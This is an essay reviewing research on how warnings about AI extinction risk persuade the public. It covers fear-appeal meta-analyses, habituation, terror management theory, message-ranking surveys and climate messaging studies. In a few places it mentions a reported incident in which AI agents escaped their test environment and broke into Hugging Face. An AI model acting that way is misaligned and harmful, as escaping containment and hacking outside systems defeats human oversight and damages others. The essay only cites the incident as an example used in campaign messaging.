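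Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed. The team also examined messages to Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups, and found no new mass movement. The one surprise was a gain for President Reagan, whose nuclear policies the campaigners opposed.

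Reagan's officials had helped shape how people understood the film. Right after it ended, Secretary of State George Shultz agreed on ABC that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that preventing one was the whole purpose of American policy. Overpeck also describes two families on opposite sides of the nuclear debate who appeared on a television news program. Both thought the film argued against relying on nuclear weapons for defense. One called it propaganda, the other a slap in the face for the complacent, and neither changed its position. Support for a freeze also had little room to grow, since as many as 8 in 10 Americans had already favored one in 1982.

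Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion by asking different questions. They interviewed the same people two weeks before the film and again afterward. By the second interview, nuclear war had become more salient to the people interviewed. They thought they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet more of them intended to do something about it, especially those who had watched the film.

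These results are compatible, because a film can make people think about nuclear war without changing which policy they prefer. The studies also differed in timing. Newspapers and magazines had been arguing about the film for weeks, so a survey on the evening of the broadcast would have missed any effect of that argument. Schofield and Pavelchak's first interviews were early enough to catch part of it. Schofield and Pavelchak also found many of the same changes among people who hadn't watched, and attributed them to the controversy. But relations with the Soviet Union were tense that autumn, and other news could have had the same effect on viewers and non-viewers.

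There is little evidence on whether any of this lasted. Six months later, a high-school senior told the *New York Times* that the nuclear issue would be a major factor in deciding how to vote, partly because of the film. Another student said he and his friends had talked about it for a few days and then got tired of it.

Polls would also miss an effect on one powerful viewer. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed" and determined to prevent a nuclear war. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and Reagan concluded that the country needed missile defenses sooner.

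### How much lasts, and who moves most

The Harvard event lasted about an hour and the headlines took a minute or two to read, but the average shifts were similar. The shift was 6.4 points on a 100-point scale at Harvard and about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale for the headlines. The comparison is rough because the audiences and questions differed, but it provides no evidence that a longer argument moves the average person much further. Even at Harvard, most people gave the same answer before and after the event.

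Hoes and Gilardi, Kestin and Soares, and Field didn't follow up with their participants, so the best guide to how long the effects last is research on persuasion in general. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports an experiment in which a chatbot shifted Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100. About a third of the shift remained weeks later. If the Harvard result faded at the same rate, about 2 points would be left, which a follow-up survey of 89 people probably couldn't distinguish from zero.

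*Durable attitude change using active processing* gives some reason to expect longer-lasting effects. People discussed an issue with an AI system, and researchers measured their attitudes immediately afterwards and 1, 7 and 18 weeks later. Most of the changes held for a week. By the seventh week only arguments told as stories still had an effect, though some overall change remained at 18 weeks. People in both of these studies had a conversation, which is probably more memorable than a headline.

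The evidence that newcomers change their views most comes almost entirely from the Harvard event. Even there, people who had heard a little changed their views about as much as those who had heard a moderate amount. The clearer difference was that both groups changed their views more than people who already knew the arguments well. In Clearer Thinking's experiment, longer descriptions of AI issues did little to raise concern among ordinary Americans, most of whom presumably weren't experts.

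Even if newcomers shift their views most when they hear a warning, public warnings may change other people more. An experiment shows everyone the message, so it measures only acceptance in Zaller's model, not reception. Outside an experiment, people who know little about AI risk often don't follow the news about it. Only 16 of the 89 people in the Harvard study had heard little or nothing about the subject, and those 16 had chosen to spend an evening on it.

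## Whether repeated frightening messages lose their effect

The public has heard many warnings of extinction since 2023, and each new one may have less effect than the last. People who say that fear doesn't work often mix this claim up with three others, and each would call for a different kind of message.

| Claim | What it predicts | What a campaigner should do if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Fear doesn't persuade | A frightening message has no more effect than a mild one | Use something other than fear |
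| Fear without a remedy backfires | A frightening message makes people less likely to act unless it offers a solution | Add a solution |
| People avoid reminders of death | A message that mentions death has less effect than one that doesn't | Leave death out |
| Fear wears off | The tenth message has less effect than the first on the same person | Change the message or find a new audience |

Only the fourth claim describes habituation, in which people respond less to the same kind of message as it is repeated. A message that people reject the first time they see it never had an effect for repetition to weaken.

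### Danger control and fear control

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat to the audience. Some succeed and others fail, and the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, the first statement of the "extended parallel process model". Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how people respond to such a message:

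1. They judge the threat, meaning how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop thinking about it.
2. If the threat seems serious, they judge efficacy. This includes response efficacy (whether the recommended action would work) and self-efficacy (whether they could carry it out). If the message doesn't mention either, they rely on what they already believe.
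3. If efficacy seems greater than the threat, they try to control the danger. Someone worried about skin cancer, for example, starts wearing sunscreen.
4. If the threat seems greater than efficacy, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that someone is manipulating them.

Witte uses the term "critical point" for the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy. Suppose a person rates their ability to do something about AI at 6 out of 10, and three warnings in a row raise the threat they perceive from 3 to 5 to 7. The first two warnings make this person more willing to act, and the third makes them give up. This would look like habituation to an outside observer, because the person responded to the first two warnings and ignored the third. But habituation would have made them less afraid, and this person gave up because they had become more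 afraid.

Witte suggests that people see the most dreaded and least understood hazards, such as radioactive waste and nuclear reactor accidents, as high in threat and low in efficacy. Extinction by AI seems to belong in this group. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who told reporters he couldn't do anything to control AI, expressed low efficacy almost exactly as the model defines it.

People in that position may want practical information more than reassurance. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments told their citizens that local reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened.

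The model is hard to test because threat and efficacy have no common scale. Researchers can't say in advance how much threat outweighs a given amount of efficacy, so they can explain almost any failed message by saying that its threat passed the critical point.

The model also fits personal health better than politics. Witte counts angry protests by people who live near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, since the protesters are rejecting the message that the reactor is safe. A campaigner for AI regulation might want such protests. Individuals can't avoid extinction by AI the way they can avoid sunburn, so pressuring a government may be the closest they can come to controlling the danger.

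### Whether fear persuades, and whether it needs a remedy

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles that reported experiments on 248 separate samples, with 27,372 people in total. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder message or none. The outcome was how far people's attitudes, intentions or behavior matched what the message recommended, expressed as

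d = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation.

Frightening messages are modestly persuasive, with an average effect of 0.29 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the frightening message will score higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Beyond a certain point, more fear doesn't seem to make a message more persuasive. In 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear, the difference in persuasion was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. A vivid description of everyone dying may therefore persuade no better than a sober account of a serious danger, although the interval also allows for a useful gain or a substantial loss.

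Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. This difference supports a weak version of the second claim, that fear works better with a remedy. The clearly positive effect of messages without an efficacy statement counts against the strong version, that fear without a remedy backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average.

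Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013). They included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not just what they thought or intended. Threat had an effect of 0.31 when efficacy was high and no reliable effect when it was low. Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threats only if a pilot study shows that their message raises efficacy.

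The two analyses reached different results largely because they used different evidence. Six well-designed studies can miss a small effect. A collection of 248 samples gives a much more precise estimate, but most of them didn't vary efficacy, so the messages with and without efficacy statements may have differed in other ways. Many also measured only attitudes or intentions, and about 80% measured the outcome on the same day. Peters, Ruiter, Kok and two colleagues later argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that good evidence doesn't support positive effects of fear appeals at all.

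Individual experiments in the larger collection support both sides. Wong and Cappella (2009) found that a threatening message had an effect of −0.01 on 277 people given low-efficacy information and 0.81 on 278 given high-efficacy information. In a much smaller study by Smalec and Klingle (2000), with 22 people in each comparison, the corresponding effects were −0.60 and 1.40. But Ordoñana and colleagues (2009) found an effect of 0.59 without an efficacy message and 0.52 with one. Frightening messages that offer no remedy seem to have weak effects on average and to be useless or harmful in some cases.

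Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, asked which kind of efficacy matters. They analyzed 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and looked only at intentions and behavior. The average effect was 0.31. This is close to the earlier estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because Albarracín worked on both analyses and the second reused more than half of the first one's samples.

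| Information in the frightening message | Effect if present | Effect if absent |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| You are able to do it | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that a solution works made a difference, but telling them that they could carry it out did not. If this holds for AI, adding "It takes two minutes to write to your representative" to a warning would help little, and adding evidence that such letters have changed laws would help more. But of the 15 articles in which Bigsby and Albarracín could compare efficacy messages within the same experiment, only one varied the two kinds of information independently. Most of the recommended actions were also ones that people already know how to do, such as using a condom or quitting smoking, so instructions might still help people who don't know how to influence AI policy.

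AI is probably most like other dangers that one person's actions barely affect. Frightening messages about the environment had an average effect of only 0.06 on intentions and behavior, across 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society. The difference may mean that these messages change what people think more than what they plan to do, which would be similar to how many voters expect extinction from AI but don't make it a priority. It could also be due to chance, since the interval around 0.24 runs from 0.02 to 0.45.

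Evidence about actual behavior is scarce even in health research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got vaccinated. It found no difference in tetanus vaccinations between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without.

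### Reminders of death

Terror management theory holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety, which people defend against in two ways. Right after a reminder of death, they push the thought away or find reasons why it doesn't apply to them. Later, once they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they protect their self-esteem and hold more firmly to the beliefs that give their lives meaning.

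*From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses this theory to argue against public warnings of extinction. It says the boldness of a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention, but most people will then dismiss the message to protect themselves. The paper suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it, and that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to. If that were right, repeating the warning to more people would achieve little.

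The theory's best-known effect may not exist. In the classic experiments, Americans who had just thought about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticized it. Many Labs 4, a replication project, repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants and did not find the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. This failure undermines the claim that a reminder of death reliably triggers this particular defense, though people may still avoid thinking about death.

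The fear-appeal experiments also offer little support. If people reject reminders of death at first and respond to them later, messages that mention death should work better after a delay. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared samples that measured the outcome at different times:

| Outcome measured | Message mentions death | Message doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 | 0.02 |
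| More than 14 days later | 0.35 | 0.46 |

They concluded that the theory had failed this test because the 95% intervals for the different delays overlapped. This standard is strict, because two results can differ by more than chance would explain even if their intervals overlap slightly. On the same day, messages that mentioned death had about half the effect of those that didn't. The difference was 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.15, which is some evidence that mentioning death weakens a message at first. But the authors' regression analysis supported their original conclusion. The samples also covered different topics, so something other than the mention of death could explain the gap. The figure of 0.79 comes from only five samples.

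Even on the least favorable reading, messages that mentioned death had a positive effect on the same day. In the AI experiments, extinction headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. They gave these ratings within minutes of reading the headlines, when denial should be strongest according to the theory. These results make it unlikely that most people simply dismiss the message, but they don't rule out other defenses. People could accept that AI is dangerous and still tell themselves that a catastrophe won't happen in their lifetime.

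The theory's second prediction is that reminders of death make people hold more firmly to what they already believe. This doesn't clearly count against extinction warnings either, because if it is right, someone who already distrusts technology companies should come to distrust them more.

### Whether the tenth warning works as well as the first

If each repetition keeps a fixed fraction *q* of the previous response, the response to the *n*th warning is

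rₙ = r₁ × qⁿ⁻¹.

With *q* = 0.5, a warning that first raises concern by 8 points raises it by 4 the second time, 2 the third and 1 the fourth. With *q* = 1, it raises concern by 8 points every time.

Habituation is different from forgetting. Someone whose concern jumps after a warning and returns to normal within a month has forgotten the first warning, but may react just as strongly to a second. A weaker response to repeated warnings can also have causes other than habituation. People who already put the risk at 90% have little room to raise their estimate. A person may reasonably ignore an argument they have heard before, because it gives them no new information. And warnings may lose credibility if the predicted disaster doesn't happen.

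Three small experiments in the collection by Tannenbaum and colleagues compared different numbers of exposures. Horowitz (1969) measured men's attitudes. Kirscht and Haefner (1973) gave general advice about diet and exercise and measured behavior more than two weeks later. Skilbeck and colleagues (1977) measured women's behavior within two weeks.

| Experiment | Exposures | People | Effect of fear (*d*) |
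|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | One | 60 | 0.37 |
| | Several | 60 | 0.10 |
| Kirscht and Haefner | One | 30 | 0.22 |
| | Two | 28 | 0.06 |
| | Three | 27 | −0.10 |
| Skilbeck and colleagues | One | 40 | −0.99 |
| | Several | 46 | −1.23 |

In all three experiments, the effect was lower with more exposures. If we compare one exposure with the largest number and give more weight to the more precise results, the average fall is 0.27. A fall that large would remove nearly all of a typical fear appeal's effect. But the margin of error is 0.50, so the true change could be anything from a fall of almost 0.8 to a rise of about 0.2. Even if repetition made no difference, three experiments would all show a change in the same direction one time in four.

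The designs of these studies raise further doubts. Horowitz measured the effect of a single exposure on the same day but the effect of several exposures after a delay, so forgetting could explain the fall in effect. Kirscht and Haefner used the word "death" in the material for people with two or three exposures but not for those with one, so the content changed as well as the number of messages. Skilbeck and colleagues found that the frightening message did worse than the comparison even after one exposure, so there was no positive effect for repetition to weaken.

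Tannenbaum and colleagues reported that fear appeals work better for one-time actions (effect size 0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21), but this concerns how often people have to act, not how often they see the message. The finding suggests that a frightening warning is better at getting people to sign a petition than to campaign for years.

Cigarette packs provide a longer test. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day may see the same warning more than 7,000 times a year. Hitchman and colleagues (2014) studied smokers between 2002 and 2011 in Canada, where packs carried large pictures, and in the United States, where they carried small text warnings. The warnings lost some of their effect in both countries, and the Canadian ones lost more but remained more effective throughout. A strong message can therefore lose its effect faster than a weak one and still be the better choice. Part of the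 decline might have occurred because smokers who took the warnings most seriously were probably more likely to quit, leaving behind those who took them less seriously.

Evidence from disaster warnings is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. People there may have learned to ignore the sirens, but the study counted casualties and did not observe how people responded. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated for the next storm. The results may differ because people have days to follow a hurricane forecast and judge the risk for themselves.

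Warnings about AI are hard to classify as false alarms. If an expert gives a one-in-ten chance of extinction within ten years, three quiet years don't prove the estimate wrong. Even ten wouldn't, because the estimate implies that extinction probably won't happen in that time. But people may not keep track of the dates and probabilities. Someone who vaguely remembers experts in 2023 predicting doom might conclude that they were wrong.

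Research on climate change is often cited as evidence of fatigue. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) found in *"Fear Won't Do It"* that frightening pictures of climate change attracted attention and made the issue seem important, but left people feeling unable to do anything about it. This supports Witte's distinction between threat and efficacy. The researchers warned that people might become desensitized, but they didn't follow the same people through repeated exposures, so the study didn't test habituation.

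### Repeated warnings about AI

None of the AI experiments described so far measured how the same people responded to a series of warnings. At the Harvard event, people who already knew the arguments well changed their estimates less than newcomers did. They may have become habituated to the warnings, or they may have already taken the arguments into account, which would produce the same result without any loss of fear.

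National polls also can't show whether repeated warnings lose their effect, because they combine the effect of each warning with the number of people it reaches. In an invented example, 40% of a country is concerned about AI. A person's first warning raises their chance of being concerned by 20 points, the second by 10, the third by 5 and the fourth by 2.5, and none of these effects fade. Warnings come in four rounds, and each round also reaches everyone an earlier round reached.

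| Round | Reached for the first time | Reached in total | Rise in national concern | National concern | Average effect on those reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.0 points | 42.0% | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 5.0 | 47.0% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 8.5 | 55.5% | 14.2 |
| 4 | 0% | 60% | 4.3 | 59.8% | 7.1 |

In round 3, for example, the rise is

0.30 × 20 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 5 = 8.5 points.

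In this example, each person's response halves with each repeated warning, yet national concern rises faster and faster for three rounds and slows only when the warnings stop reaching new people. A growing audience could also have hidden a weakening response in the United States, where unprompted mentions of AI as a likely cause of extinction have risen since 2022.

A flat series of polls is just as ambiguous. If every warning raises national concern by 4 points and people forget all of it before the next one, polls taken just before each warning will show no change. This isn't habituation, because the last warning works as well as the first. Falling concern doesn't prove habituation either. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction fell for a time but then recovered, which a permanent loss of sensitivity can't easily explain. The later warnings may have reached new people, or they may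 have worked because they were different, as a break-in by AI agents is different from an open letter.

To test habituation directly, researchers would need to control how many warnings people see. For eight weeks, they could send half the participants a weekly article about extinction by AI and the other half a weekly article about something else. They would then randomly divide each half again, giving some people a new warning and the others a neutral text. If people habituate, the new warning should have less effect on those who have already read eight others.

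Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the new warning raises ratings by 0.25 points on a five-point scale among people who haven't had the earlier ones, about the effect Hoes and Gilardi found, and by half as much among those who have. If answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about

(2.8 × 2 / 0.125)² ≈ 2,000 people

in each of the four groups, or 8,000 altogether, before allowing for anyone who drops out.

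The researchers should also ask how afraid people feel and record whether they choose to read more about AI, because both habituation and Witte's fear control could make people ignore the ninth warning. People who had habituated would feel less afraid than they did at the start, while people in fear control would be avoiding the subject because they were still frightened. A warning that offered a believable solution might get the frightened group's attention back.

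## Personal-relevance messages compared with warnings of extinction

Messages about jobs, children or the environment did better than warnings of extinction in two large tests, one American and one British. Campaigners who want to prevent extinction benefit from this only if the people those messages attract also support measures against extinction, and nobody has shown that they do.

Personal-relevance messages describe how a risk could affect the audience's own work, family or daily life. They may avoid the helplessness that extinction warnings can cause, because people can do something about some of these risks. For example, a worried parent can at least take away a child's phone.

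### The psychological case

Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues argue for this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They base their case on the claim that people avoid reminders of death, on the self-reference effect, and on how badly people judge exponential growth.

The self-reference effect is the tendency to remember information better after relating it to oneself. In a 1977 experiment by Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker, people answered different questions about a list of adjectives, such as whether a word rhymed with another or whether it described them. They later recalled the words best when they had been asked whether the words described them. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that extinction by AI is hard to engage with because nothing in anyone's life resembles it, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child who confided in a chatbot.

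But people can remember a message without believing it or acting on it. In a 1981 experiment on persuasion, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, working with Rachel Goldman, told students about a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation. Some students heard that it might start the next year, and others that it might start in ten years, long after they had left. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded more to whether the proposal came from an expert source.

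Most people who expect a catastrophe from AI in the distant future are like the students who would never take the exam. But personal relevance helps only good arguments, because it makes people examine any argument more closely. This may be why the message that AI makes people dumber did poorly in the focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber.

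Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If an ability doubles every six months, after five years it is

2¹⁰ = 1,024 times

its original level. Someone who saw it grow from 1 to 2 in the first six months, and expected it to gain 1 every six months after that, would predict only 11. Trippenbach and colleagues note that educated people make this mistake even when they know about the bias. They argue that scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself therefore feel unrealistic to the public.

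The bias could well make people think dangerous AI is further off than it is. But it should also make them underestimate how soon AI could take their jobs, so it doesn't clearly favor either message. And about two thirds of Americans already say AI is advancing too quickly.

### How people chose between 18 messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18.

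This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

Suppose 100 people see the same four messages once. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Message | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 12 | 25 | −0.13 |
| Extinction | 8 | 55 | −0.47 |

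The scores add up to zero because every question produces one "best" and one "worst". Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if all of them are persuasive.

With forced choices, people can't rate everything highly. The Clearer Thinking survey asked about one issue at a time, and Travis M. found that average concern was above "somewhat concerned" for 15 of 16 AI issues, including superintelligence. Job loss came fourth, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Ratings like these make it hard to tell which issue a campaign should choose. Forced choices separate the messages much more clearly. Each message in the American test appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences in the overall scores.

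Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also scored very well. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. Inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lower, with existential risk last. The paper's abstract overstates this by saying that existential risk came last "across all demographics". It was worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

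The details don't fit the self-reference effect very well. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although many of them must be retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which few Americans have experienced, did better than messages about mental health, which affects nearly everyone at some point. Concern for other people explains some of these results better. In Clearer Thinking's survey, far more people worried mainly about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives.

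The wording of individual messages also mattered. One of the three mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that leaving it out would raise the theme's average to about zero. Three weak messages about extinction could likewise put that theme last.

### Why last place may not mean failure

A message can rank last and still persuade people. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12% of readers to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would get 11%. If everyone noticed the slight difference, they might all choose the jobs message as best and the extinction message as worst. The scores would then be +1 and −1, the furthest apart they can be, even though the messages work almost equally well.

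An average score can also hide a committed minority, which matters because few political movements need a majority of the public to join. If 20 people out of 100 find the extinction message the most compelling and the other 80 find it the least compelling, it scores −0.6. A bland message that nobody picks as either best or worst scores 0. But if people act only on the message they find most compelling, 20 people would act on the extinction message and nobody would act on the bland one.

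The test recorded which messages people thought would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether anyone signed anything, and people often predict their own behavior badly. Their focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore lead people to retrain instead of protest.

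The fieldwork lasted only two days and took place less than two months after the reports of Adam Raine's suicide. In focus groups, people repeatedly mentioned that case when they talked about children. The ranking might have been different a year later, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The paper's authors also had a stake in the result, because they advocate the strategy they tested. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The think tank's summary of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", which a ranking of messages cannot show. The paper does acknowledge that there is no direct experimental evidence that its psychological explanations apply to AI.

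### Tests that measured something else

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that Social Change Lab, an organization that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing people were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

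These scores are an index, so they don't mean that reading about environmental harm made seven times as many people act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines people who read about different harms. The lab planned for eight groups in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the final trial also had eight, each contained about 430 people, and the signing rates in two groups would have had to differ by about 6 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

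Extinction came last in both countries, which makes it less likely that the American result was due to chance. The top of the ranking is less certain, because job loss ranked first in the United States but scored only 58 in Britain, and the American test had no environmental theme. According to the essay, people were more likely to act when they felt angry, when the harm was happening now and when they were concerned about others. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. So a message may not need to be about the audience's own life, as long as the harm is current and someone is to blame.

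The essay also compares two campaigns. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, held its largest protest so far in London in February 2026, and about 300 people attended. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is weak evidence about the messages, because signing a petition is much easier than traveling to a protest. The Pennsylvanians also had a specific decision they could realistically change, so their success may have had more to do with efficacy than with relevance.

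Engagious tested a different approach, which starts with immediate harms and works up to catastrophe. In July and August 2026, it ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions while they listened to a script. The most successful version had four parts:

1. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children.
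2. It then described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face.
3. Next came future dangers, from people using AI to cause a catastrophe to AI threatening humans by itself.
4. It ended with specific laws, such as government testing and a way to turn off AI in a crisis.

The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence for future dangers. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in, which most participants hadn't heard about, and people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

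If this result holds up, talking about jobs or citing famous names isn't enough to make a catastrophe seem plausible, and a real event does more. But Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction.

Participants supported the proposed laws whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll that asked some questions in several ways, and it also found that support for oversight persisted across the framings. People may not need a frightening or personally relevant message to support regulation, but a message may matter more for whether they act on that support.

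A warning of catastrophe can also be concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a test of several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only story set in a hypothetical future, yet it was more compelling than stories from real news reports. The American ranking compared messages about jobs with messages about extinction, which differ in both the size of the harm and how easy it is to imagine. The nerve-agent story suggests that how easy a harm is to imagine could matter at least as much as its size.

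### Closeness and gloom in 63 countries

Climate researchers have studied similar messages on a much larger scale. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One reduced "psychological distance" by making climate change feel closer in place and time, and closer to the people one knows. Another used gloomy messages about its consequences to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a passage of literature.

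The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious task that involved picking out particular numbers, and the researchers paid for a real tree for every page they completed.

| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|
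| Belief | Reducing psychological distance | +2.3% |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to a future generation | +2.6% |
| Sharing information | Arousing negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Planting trees | None | No exercise beat the control |

Messages that made the threat feel close strengthened belief the most, and gloomy messages increased sharing the most, but both reduced the number of trees people planted. If messages about AI have similar effects, a campaign could get many people to repost a warning without getting any of them to do something that takes effort.

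Tree planting may have dropped because people ran out of patience, as the exercises that reduced it also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other exercises increased tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. Another possibility is that thinking about how serious climate change is made planting a few trees seem pointless. A reminder that the danger is close could have that effect as easily as a gloomy message.

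Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change even among people who had doubted it, while negative emotions made doubters less supportive of climate policies. How skeptics respond could matter more for AI, because average belief in climate change in the study was about 86 out of 100, and far fewer people believe that AI will cause extinction.

In the most effective exercise for policy support, participants wrote a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. This result fits what people chose in the American test of AI messages. Like the messages about children, the letter made a distant danger matter through someone they loved.

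Making a message personal doesn't always make it effective. Environmental organizations often tell people the size of their own carbon footprint, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which compared many strategies, found that this didn't change behavior. A test of 17 messages on 31,324 Americans found that positive messages did most to encourage collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Warnings about jobs and extinction are both negative, so tests that compare only those two could miss a more effective positive message.

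Experts should be cautious about relying on intuition here. Behavioral scientists predicted the American results of the 63-country study better than the public did for belief and policy support. For tree planting, neither group predicted better than a simple rule such as "nothing will have any effect".

### The case for direct warnings

Money for retraining or a tax on automation could completely satisfy people who respond to a message about jobs, but would do nothing to prevent extinction. Opponents of a data center may be content if the company builds it in another state.

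Trippenbach and colleagues reply that some laws would help with both kinds of risk. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with those powers could later use them against larger dangers. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment".

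They also admit that the process could stop at parental controls, which would calm the public without making advanced AI any safer. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a more hopeful example: the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content that harmed her. But the essay calls the overlap between such laws and what the most advanced AI requires "the least proven claim here".

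Some campaigners have tried recruiting people through other harms of AI and given up. One PauseAI organizer expected people who joined for other reasons to come to worry about extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, and nobody responded. The organizer now thinks extinction should come first in everything the group does. One failed appeal to artists is weak evidence of how parents or truck drivers would respond, but it is a rare case of someone trying the strategy and reporting the result.

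The Existential Risk Observatory has for years told the public directly about the risk of extinction from AI. After its fourth survey, it wrote that "AI existential risk awareness is robustly rising among the general public", but it thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction, rather than job loss, was still unlikely. In its surveys, people aware of the risk often supported strong measures such as a government-mandated pause, as did some who weren't aware of it.

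Direct arguments can change beliefs, at least briefly. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares found that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. These figures exaggerate the change, because people chose from a few broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* also found that written arguments pushed people's estimates up slightly more than down.

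Candor is another reason to warn people directly about extinction. A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone but talks only about jobs is withholding the main reason for the campaign. Supporters who find out later may feel used, and opponents would have a reason to tell them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* takes the opposite view: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones."

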